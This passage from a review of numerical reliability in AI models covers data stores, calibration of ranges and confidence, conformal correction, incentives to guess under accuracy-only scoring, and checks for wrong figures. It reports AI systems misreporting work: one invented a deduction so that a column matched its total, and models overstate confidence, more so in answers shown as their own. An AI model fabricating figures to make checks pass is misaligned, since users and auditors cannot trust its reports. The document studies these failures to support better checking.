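The strictest arrangement keeps approved figures in a store, each with its source, date and unit. The model writes a reference to an entry, and an ordinary program inserts the figure. If the store holds no suitable entry, the answer has a gap. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) describes a related design in which a model may report only computed results, and each figure carries the identifiers of the records used to compute it.

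Such a store prevents invented and miscopied digits, but recent agents seldom miscopy. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about American company filings. They checked whether each figure's digits and arithmetic matched the source, and whether the figure referred to the right company, item, period, unit and group.

| | Digits and arithmetic match | Refers to the right thing |
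|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% |

In one answer, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in a video game company. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. In another answer, Claude misread a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million. A data store that supplied 256 or 542 would have prevented these mistakes only if a program also inserted the owner's name and the unit from the same entry into the answer.

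The search tool in this test often missed some of the documents the agents needed, which accounts for part of the errors. Zhu and colleagues also had to correct their automatic scorer repeatedly, and the corrections raised Claude's score in the right-hand column from 70.8% to 93.8%. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample of the final results found the same general pattern.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 190 wrong answers by financial agents by cause. It attributed 76.3% to missing, wrong or unsupported source data, 16.8% to a wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and only 1.1% to arithmetic or signs. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked it, so the exact shares are uncertain, but arithmetic is clearly a minor cause. An agent can also misreport a correct calculation. One worked out −27 + 21 = −6, then reported an increase of $6 million.

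### A calculator inside the network

Tools also take time, and the model must recognise when to use one and set up the request correctly. Kreitner and colleagues call both tools and long written calculations "crutches", and propose BitTokens to let a model calculate internally. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) takes a middle course by building an ordinary calculator into Llama 3.1 8B.

When the user's question ends, a small trained component reads the two numbers and the operation from the model's hidden states. Fixed instructions on the same chip then calculate the result exactly. A second trained component feeds the result back into the hidden states, and the model writes it out as usual. The added components have 17 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion, and the model's original weights stay the same.

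The modified model got 98–99% of the answers right on a benchmark of basic arithmetic, including multiplication, with numbers of up to five digits. But it makes only one calculation per question, and the researchers tested it on simple wordings such as "What is 892 - 8?". The loan formula needs several operations, so it would have to be split into single calculations. A built-in calculator also gives the user no program to inspect and, like any calculator, doesn't check whether the 7.2% is correct.

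### Whether quantitative work needs a different kind of model

Vandeventer and colleagues think that giving language models tools is not enough. They argue that language is the wrong medium for important quantitative decisions, because a model trained on text learns descriptions of the world rather than the records themselves. They propose "Large Quantitative Models", trained directly on a field's own data, such as an insurer's claims. Such a model would trace every output to source records, give calibrated ranges, abstain when it had too little evidence, and represent its field in a form that people can inspect. A language model would only translate the user's question and put the result into words.

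Their main premise is that a description loses information that no model can recover. They support it with a standard result from information theory:

P(error) ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Here m is the number of possible answers, and η is the uncertainty remaining after reading the description, measured in bits. Suppose a report says only that the firm's sales "fell slightly", which leaves 1,000 equally likely figures. Then η is about 9.97, and a model of any size that has only the report must be wrong at least 90% of the time.

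The result is correct, but it applies only to a model that sees nothing except the description. A model that queries the firm's accounts has the record itself. Vandeventer and colleagues accept this for small problems but reply that large records don't fit into the text a model can read at once. Code largely removes this limit, since a program can go through millions of rows and return one total.

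Their other premises, about the process, are that a language model can give different answers to the same question, often can't trace a figure to the records behind it, and expresses its confidence only as generated text. They agree that tools help, and say that a language model that leaves the data and arithmetic to tools is already doing what they recommend. They still object to code that the language model writes for itself, because it may write a different program next time. Saving, reviewing and reusing one program removes much of that problem, but the program can still be wrong, as the medical system that confused hydrocortisone with cortisone showed.

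The case for giving a language model tools and checks assumes that people can verify each step separately. Guan and colleagues tested such a system, in which a language model extracts the figures and their context, fixed rules check them, and the system accepts the answer, rejects it or abstains. On general financial questions, 76.7% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 46.8% with no checking. Where it could compare answers with machine-readable company filings, 99.8% of accepted answers were correct. So the approach works much better when a program can check answers against an official record.

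The evidence for the alternative is thinner. Vandeventer and colleagues report one test, on detecting intruders in a computer network, in which a structured model made the decisions and a language model explained them. The combined system had the highest precision of the graph-based systems compared, with 91% of its alarms correct. They concede that it was not a full Large Quantitative Model, and their reported comparison doesn't include a language model with tools. All three researchers work with a company that develops the kind of system they propose.

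Most errors in the financial tests came from choosing the wrong period, company, definition or unit, often while translating a question into a request for data. A Large Quantitative Model would still depend on a language model for that translation, which could still lead to such errors. It might help more with estimates and forecasts, such as the default rate of similar firms, where no formula or stored figure gives the answer. But a language model could also get that estimate by calling a lender's ordinary statistical model, trained on past loans, as a tool.

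## Asking for a range or a confidence level

If asked, a model will give a range or a confidence level for figures the firm's owner can't look up, such as next year's sales. Tests of both have mostly found that models are overconfident, and how overconfident they are depends on the kind of question and how the user asks.

### Four ways to measure uncertainty

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
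| Ask for a percentage | "How sure are you that sales will exceed $600,000?" | The percentage is generated text, like the forecast itself |
| Ask for a range | "Give a range with a 90% chance of containing next year's sales" | The range is usually too narrow |
| Read the token probabilities | The model gives "7" a 40% probability as the first digit of the interest rate | Many services hide them, and written working distorts them |
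| Repeat the question | Ask 20 times, then drop the lowest and highest answers | An error that recurs every time doesn't show up |

Token probabilities seem the most direct measure of a model's confidence, since the model has to calculate them anyway. They are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but later training makes them worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after that later training on multiple-choice questions. The paper grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen3 30B, the gap grew from 4 percentage points to 14. Across the six models, it grew by about 16 points on average, even though the models got slightly more questions right.

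Token probabilities are also less useful as a measure of confidence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give C a high probability as the next token, however poor the reasoning was. Access to token probabilities is limited too. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues could get enough of them from only one of the three companies whose commercial models they scored.

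Most users are therefore left with asking the model, once or several times.

### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is a poor test of ranges, because a model could get perfect coverage by answering "between zero and a trillion dollars" every time. The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, also charges for width:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value)

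Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and the distance is zero if the range contains the true value. α is the allowed chance that the range misses the true value. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each dollar by which the range misses adds 20 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two models give 90% ranges for the firm's sales:

| Range | Score if sales are $630,000 | Score if sales are $580,000 |
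|---|---|---|
| $600,000 to $650,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 + 20 × 20,000 = 450,000 |
| $540,000 to $700,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

Because of the factor 2/α, reporting an honest range gives the best expected score. Lowering the bottom of the range by one dollar always loses one point, but it saves 20 points whenever sales turn out to be below the range. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such low sales is above 1 in 20. The same holds at the top, so the range with the best expected score leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% range should.

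When a test mixes small and large quantities, a single question about billions can dominate the score. The usual fix is to take logarithms before scoring. A range of 100 to 200 then counts the same as one of 1 million to 2 million, and missing by a factor of two is penalized equally at any size.

### A thousand questions from the news

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models to give a 90% range for each of 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The answers came out between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

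None of the 11 reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The best model missed about two times in ten instead of one, and the worst nearly four.

Coverage fell as the quantities grew. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models gave ranges that contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' coverage was below 65%, and several models' was below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have a poor sense of scale. Part of the difference may be that small counts are easier to cover, since a range of 3 to 7 includes half the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The firm's sales of $612,000 are in the group where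 the models did worst.

The ranges were still too narrow when the models could search. Searching helped the weaker open models most. GPT-5.1's ranges contained the answer 76–78% of the time when it had only a short background note, depending on its reasoning effort, and 74.6% of the time when it could search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70–73% to 68.0%. Coverage was also lower on questions where the models searched more, falling from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The extra rounds probably didn't cause the drop, because models search longer when a question is hard, but a long search is still a reason to trust the range less.

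Stating a confidence level in the request, which any user can do, improved coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for a range without saying how certain it should be, its coverage was 68.2%, compared with 75.3% when they asked for 90% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67.0% to 73.6% with the same change. More reasoning also helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.

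Some of the questions are closer to look-ups than forecasts. One asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, and another asks for the confirmed death toll of an air crash that had happened months earlier. It isn't clear whether such questions raise or lower the scores. A model that finds the correct figure can easily give a range that contains it, but one that finds an early death toll, later corrected, may give a narrow range around the wrong number.

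Newer models have since replaced all those tested. They may well come closer to 90%, because newer versions in the test generally did better than older ones from the same company. However, GPT-5.4's coverage was less than one percentage point higher than GPT-5.1's, and its logarithmic Winkler score was worse.

### Asking for more certainty

If a model's 90% ranges are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to ask for 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues tried this in 2025 with small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their test, FermiEval, uses rough estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies).

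On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Certainty requested | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the right-hand column, the researchers told the model to answer with the power of ten as a whole number. They took the probabilities of the possible first tokens and added numbers to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the requested level. The range runs from the smallest number in the set to the largest. These ranges came much closer to the target, but at 90% their Winkler score was worse than that of the stated ranges (33.3 against 27.9), so the extra coverage required much wider ranges. The method also works only when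 the answer fits in one token and the model gives it without written working.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage stays flat because of what they call a perception tunnel. Each time the model answers, it behaves as if it saw only one randomly placed slice of the plausible values and took that slice for the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even a range covering the whole slice contains the true value only about 65% of the time. They prove that, if this is true, a user could recover a proper 90% range by asking many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The flat coverage fits the hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it, since a model that had only learned what ranges usually look like would also give similar ones at every confidence level.

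More recent and larger models do adjust their ranges to the confidence level requested. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their ranges when asked for 95% confidence instead of 80%, but not by enough, and the shortfall was greatest at 95%.

### Whether a wide range means a poor estimate

Ranges that are too narrow on average could still be useful if models gave wider ranges for their worse estimates. The owner could then trust an estimate with a narrow range more than one with a wide range. In QuantSightBench, every model showed this pattern to some degree.

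Renda and colleagues asked models to estimate unpublished statistics. They found that a model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on health questions, but not reliably so on job postings or company finances. The ranges were narrowest, relative to the errors, for company finances, where even the best models needed two to three standard deviations around the estimate to cover 80% of the true values. If their bell curves had been right, about 1.3 would have been enough. On job postings, the ranges were, if anything, too wide.

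When someone combines a model's estimate with data, overconfidence of this size can make the result less accurate than the data alone. The earlier example gave equal weight to a model's estimate of $700,000 and an average of $560,000 from five real firms, for a combined $630,000. If the model's typical error is really twice the stated error, its estimate should get only a fifth of the total weight, and the combined figure should be $588,000. An owner who kept equal weights would have a typical error of about $100,000, compared with $89,000 from the five firms alone.

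### Stated percentages

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 to OpenAI's o3, to give a confidence level for their answers on six sets of questions. The stated confidence averaged 88%, and the answers were right 79% of the time.

That nine-point gap is an average of errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and most were underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

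Michael and colleagues wanted to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, so they asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also had to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for each guess.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
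|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Guessing to within one year is about as hard as forecasting the firm's sales to within a few thousand dollars. For guesses that precise, the models' stated confidence was more than three times what it should have been.

Reasoning models did much better on this task. Across all four margins, the five in the study averaged 53.5% confidence against an actual 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, so the difference between a stated 80% and 85% means little. The models may have seen the life tables in training, which would make this task easier than one about an unlisted firm.

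Models also tend to report more confidence in an answer that appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its possible answers and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The six open models gave a percentage 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as their own reply. On word problems with numerical answers, the difference was 10 points. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, gave a percentage 11 points higher on the multiple-choice questions.

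The models' percentages were also inconsistent. Each multiple-choice question had four possible answers, only one of them right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When they appeared as the user's, it was between 135% and 243%.

The researchers presented each of the four answers in turn as the model's own, so most were answers it would not have given. The size of the effect may differ for answers that a model reaches by itself. But the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest is easy to apply: put the answer into the user's message before asking about confidence. The owner could open a new conversation, write "Someone estimates that 4% of firms like mine default", and ask how likely that estimate is to be within one percentage point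 of the true rate.

### Models of late 2026

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 agents, including some of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The agents received a story and a table of made-up data, and could write and run code to work out, for example, how much irrigation increases soil erosion. Some tasks required a 95% range. In others, the data could not settle the question, so the right response was to decline to answer.

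Ranges were the weakest part of every model's performance. The 95% ranges contained the true value too rarely, both on a set of 100 realistic tasks and on a harder set of 200. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the range was too narrow. On the harder set, GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the 12 models on tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, getting 90% correct, but it ranked fourth overall because its ranges were poor.

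This task differs from forecasting sales from general knowledge because the agents had data and could use standard statistical formulas. Such formulas often account only for sampling error. The harder tasks also provided only noisy measurements of key variables, and an agent that ignored that noise would give too narrow a range. Better reasoning and access to code evidently haven't removed the overconfidence. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

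### Widening ranges to fit past misses

Someone with a record of a model's past ranges and the true values can correct new ranges without changing the model. The method is called conformal prediction. For each past question i, with range lᵢ to uᵢ and true value yᵢ, it calculates how far the truth was outside the range:

sᵢ = max(lᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − uᵢ)

This is negative if the range contained the truth. The next step is to sort the n results from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where

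k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

Call that value q. The corrected range for a new question is l − q to u + q.

Suppose a lender has 99 past sales forecasts for small firms, each with a 90% range. Then k is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th value, q, is $30,000, the lender widens every new range by $30,000 at each end. If the model's past ranges had been too wide, q would be negative and the lender would narrow the new ranges.

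If the new question comes from the same mix as the past ones, its miss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th value is at least 90%. This holds regardless of how the model works or how bad its original ranges were, but it requires at least 9 past questions for a 90% range and 99 for a 99% range.

In FermiEval, the correction brought 99% ranges to almost exactly 99% coverage and cut their Winkler score by 59% on average, but it made the ranges wider. Suppose a model puts a quantity between 10⁵ and 10⁷, and its past misses show that the range needs two more powers of ten at each end. The corrected range runs from 10³ (a thousand) to 10⁹ (a billion). It reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but few decisions would be the same at both ends. The actual corrections may have been even larger. The corrected 99% ranges had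 an average score of about 119, measured in powers of ten. Since only about one in a hundred missed, either the ranges were dozens of powers of ten wide or the few misses were that far off.

The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions. If half of a lender's questions concern small firms and half concern large ones, ranges that cover every small firm but only 80% of the large ones still reach 90% overall. A borrower with a large firm would then be relying on a range with only 80% coverage. This is a realistic worry because models' ranges are less likely to contain the true value when quantities are large. Correcting each group separately solves the problem but takes more data.

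Even the average coverage depends on which past cases were sampled. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of options instead of a range. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from about 86% to 94% depending on the sample of past questions. One model distinguished the options so poorly in Arabic that its sets had to include roughly nine tenths of them.

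The guarantee fails when the new questions differ from the old. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured this in simulation models, which pose the same statistical problem as language models. Corrected 95% ranges covered 95.3% of cases like the past ones, 89.5% after a moderate change in conditions and 81.3% after a larger one. Giving more weight to the past cases that most resembled the new ones restored the coverage. But after the larger change, the 500 weighted cases provided only as much information as about 175 unweighted ones. The method also requires an estimate of how conditions have changed. A lender whose past forecasts all come from years of steady growth has no such estimate for the first year of a recession.

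### Why training can reward guessing

Models are overconfident partly because of how developers test them. Most tests count the share of right answers and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little. Developers rely partly on such scores to choose between versions of a model and between training methods.

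Two OpenAI models show how misleading the scores can be. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the same 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini became more accurate, with 21.8% against 20.2%. It had scored lower before because it declined to answer when unsure.

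This pressure comes on top of the errors left by pretraining, and it discourages safeguards. Kalai and colleagues tried one in which the model abstains if two of its answers disagree. It reduced wrong answers in four leading models but also lowered their accuracy (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who judged by accuracy alone would leave it out.

### Putting a price on errors

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. That is more than zero only if

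p > L/(1 + L).

L is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. With L = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, with L = 3 more than 75%, and with L = 9 more than 90%. If a correct default rate would save the owner $1,000 and a wrong one would cost $9,000, L is 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then lose the owner $1,000 on average (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $9,000).

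Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a statement of the scoring.

| | Share right, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score. In all cases but one, the models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was told to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. At L = 9, fewer than 90% were right.

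These models date from 2025, and SimpleQA consists of obscure questions. The recall test AA-Omniscience gives a rough idea of progress since then. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of its questions right and about 12% wrong, which would score 0.43 at L = 3 but −0.29 at L = 9. The model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated these penalties.

The rule sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", which suits a birthday better than a sales forecast, where being off by 1% is less serious than being off by half. The Winkler score is the equivalent for ranges, with a known penalty for each dollar by which the range misses the actual figure. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using its logarithmic form as a training reward, so that models practise giving ranges of the right width.

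Until developers do so, the owner can state the penalty for a wrong answer in the request: "A wrong figure would hurt me nine times as much as a right one would help me, so answer only if you are more than 90% sure." The evidence from the four models suggests that this would remove some wrong answers, but that fewer than 90% of the remaining answers would be right.

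## Finding the wrong numbers

Checks on a model's figures range from a few seconds of thought to a classifier trained on hidden states. The table lists the main checks, roughly from least to most demanding, and the errors each can catch.

| Check | Recalled figure | Figure read from a document | Calculated figure | Estimate or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and order of magnitude | Gross errors | Wrong scale or unit | Gross errors | Gross errors |
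| Totals that must add up | Few | Errors that break a total | Errors that break a total | Few |
| Recalculation | None | None | Wrong arithmetic | Wrong arithmetic in the working |
| Tracing to a source | Most | Most | Wrong inputs | Wrong inputs |
| Asking again | Errors that vary | Errors that vary | Errors that vary | Errors that vary |
| A second model | Errors the two don't share | Errors the two don't share | Errors the two don't share | Errors the two don't share |
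| Reading hidden states | Some | Some | Some | Untested in the studies below |

### Size, units and totals

A rough range is often enough to expose a gross error. Repaying $240,000 in 120 payments takes $2,000 a month before interest, and the first month's interest at 7.2% is $1,440. The loan payment must therefore be between $2,000 and $3,440, which rules out $281 and $17,284 but not $2,937, the payment at the wrong interest rate. A rough estimate also exposes the error in the claim that operating profit "fell by 4.5%", because a fall from $46,100 to $41,600 is about 10%.

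Accounts also contain figures that must agree with each other. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, measured how many errors a program can find by checking 15 such relationships. Panda copied the financial statements of 43 large US companies and changed one figure in each copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%.

The program found 52.8% of the 1,942 planted errors. It caught every mismatch between statements, but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years. The size of an error hardly mattered at the strictest setting, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the figure. The program raised no false alarms, but Panda had chosen rules that the correct statements were certain to satisfy. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. Some of the added rules treated incomplete lists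 as complete, for example by expecting capital spending to equal all the cash spent on investment.

A model can also invent a figure that makes a total add up. *LAVA* (2026), on auditing financial documents, describes a system that made up a deduction so that the arithmetic matched the stated total. In the firm's accounts, gross profit of $187,000 less operating profit of $41,600 leaves $145,400 of overheads. If the accounts mention only wages of $98,000 and rent of $30,000, a model could add "insurance, $17,400" and the column would sum to $145,400.

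### Recalculating

Recalculation is an easy way to catch wrong arithmetic, provided the model has stated its formula and inputs. The checker has to decide how large a difference to allow. *FinGround* (2026), a system for checking financial answers, rebuilds derived figures from table cells using 47 formula templates and allows a 0.5% difference for rounding. That tolerance would miss a real mistake in the loan example, because the payment with interest compounded twice a year, $2,798, is only 0.47% below the $2,811 for monthly compounding. Someone who has the exact inputs can require a match to the dollar.

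In a trial with analysts, the system missed 27 of the hallucinations (3.8%). About 15 of these were calculations whose inputs the system had not retrieved.

Recalculating numbers can catch many more errors than asking a model to look for mistakes. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested both methods on numbers that AI agents had written into research drafts. A human checker working from the raw files found 13 errors. A program that recomputed each number from the raw data caught 11 of them, while an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet caught two. The program also flagged 24 correct numbers, eight of them because its instructions computed a different quantity from the one in the text.

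The human checker also made mistakes, approving six numbers that two separate model audits had both found to be wrong. In three of those cases, the checker relied on a written note in a results file instead of checking the data.

### Tracing a figure to its source

Tracing a figure means finding it in the original record and checking that it refers to the same company, item, period and unit. A note, summary or second article that repeats the figure isn't enough, because the error may have started there.

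A plausible invented figure can pass every check except a search for it in the source. Suppose the model tells the firm's owner that interest payments were $12,400, although the accounts don't give them. The amount is reasonable for a firm of this size, and the owner has no figures from which to recalculate it. The model may repeat the amount if asked again, a second model may rate it as plausible, and a probe would give only a score. By looking for the amount in the accounts, the owner can discover that it has no basis.

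Claims without digits are harder to trace because there is no numeral to search for. One example is "stable debt levels", which belongs to the hardest of Li and Liu's three levels of detection. Tracing can confirm the inputs to an estimate or a forecast, such as the sales figure a forecast starts from, but not the result, since no record contains it.

### Asking the model again

A number that a model has little basis for may change when the user asks again. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well such changes reveal wrong answers. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set based on company filings. Each question required the model to find one to three values in an excerpt and use them in a calculation, such as a percentage change. Wang then had the models answer eight more times on every question they had got wrong and on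 a sample of those they had got right. The shares below are weighted to represent the full set, and the last column is approximate.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when all eight repeats agreed | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 23% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 15% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 20% | 64% |

Disagreement among a model's answers to the same question is a strong warning, since most answers that varied were wrong, but agreement is less reassuring. Qwen gave the same answer every time to 82% of the questions, so agreement lowered the chance of an error only from 30% to 23%.

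Agreement can be even less informative with multiple-choice questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement predicted correctness better on competition mathematics with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, for every model and prompt tested. This may be because two wrong answers are much less likely to match by chance among 1,000 possible numbers than among four options.

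This check may be less useful for larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, errors that changed between attempts became much rarer, but errors that stayed the same did not. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but asking again exposes a smaller share of them.

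Researchers usually score error detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector that compared repeated answers scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that stayed the same each time, so it was little or no better than guessing.

Two other signals come from the model's output. Token probabilities scored 0.46 to 0.63 on the same errors, and self-assessment scored 0.53 to 0.75. For self-assessment, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

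A user can also check an answer by asking the opposite question. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a user can detect this without knowing the right answer. But the check misses a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards, because it rejects the true claim and accepts the false one without contradicting itself.

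### Asking a second model

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give the share of false claims that two models both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average in the study for models' text answers, both accept 2.1%. The second opinion still helps, but four times as many false claims get through as one would expect from independent models.

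The study covered 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests paired each false claim with a true one, so the share should be lower in a report that is mostly right. Choosing a second model from a different family made little difference. When the researchers used one kind of probe to read the models' judgments, the share of false claims that both accepted was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With another kind of probe, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

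Other studies disagree about how often models share mistakes, partly because they use different kinds of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and found less overlap. Among the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. The second result is more relevant to figures because they are also open-ended answers, but it comes from older models.

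A vote among several models can't produce the right answer when all of them get the question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found open-ended mathematics questions that every one of them got wrong.

Asking several models helps least with forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If the models are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts with that correlation reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the owner should not treat three similar sales forecasts as three independent opinions.

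### Asking models to audit accounts

A user might also give a model a whole set of accounts and ask it to find the mistakes. Panda tested 14 models this way on 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with one planted error each. The table compares six of them with the program that checks fixed rules.

| Checker | Planted errors found | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
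| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. A model that flags every statement catches every error, but its flags are useless for telling wrong statements from correct ones.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score is partly an artefact, because some planted errors had stray decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement otherwise in whole millions. After Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 found 79.0% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Newer Claude models did far worse, so a good result doesn't carry over from one version to the next.

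The false alarms rarely came from bad arithmetic. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model found a real difference between numbers but misread what it meant. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. A calculator would have confirmed the difference, which consisted of assets that the simplified statement didn't list.

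Panda's prompt may have encouraged this, because it listed sums to check without warning that the statements might leave items out. Panda also wrote a version with that warning, but has not compared the models on it. Someone who tries this check can add the warning and include a few accounts known to be correct to see whether the model flags those too.

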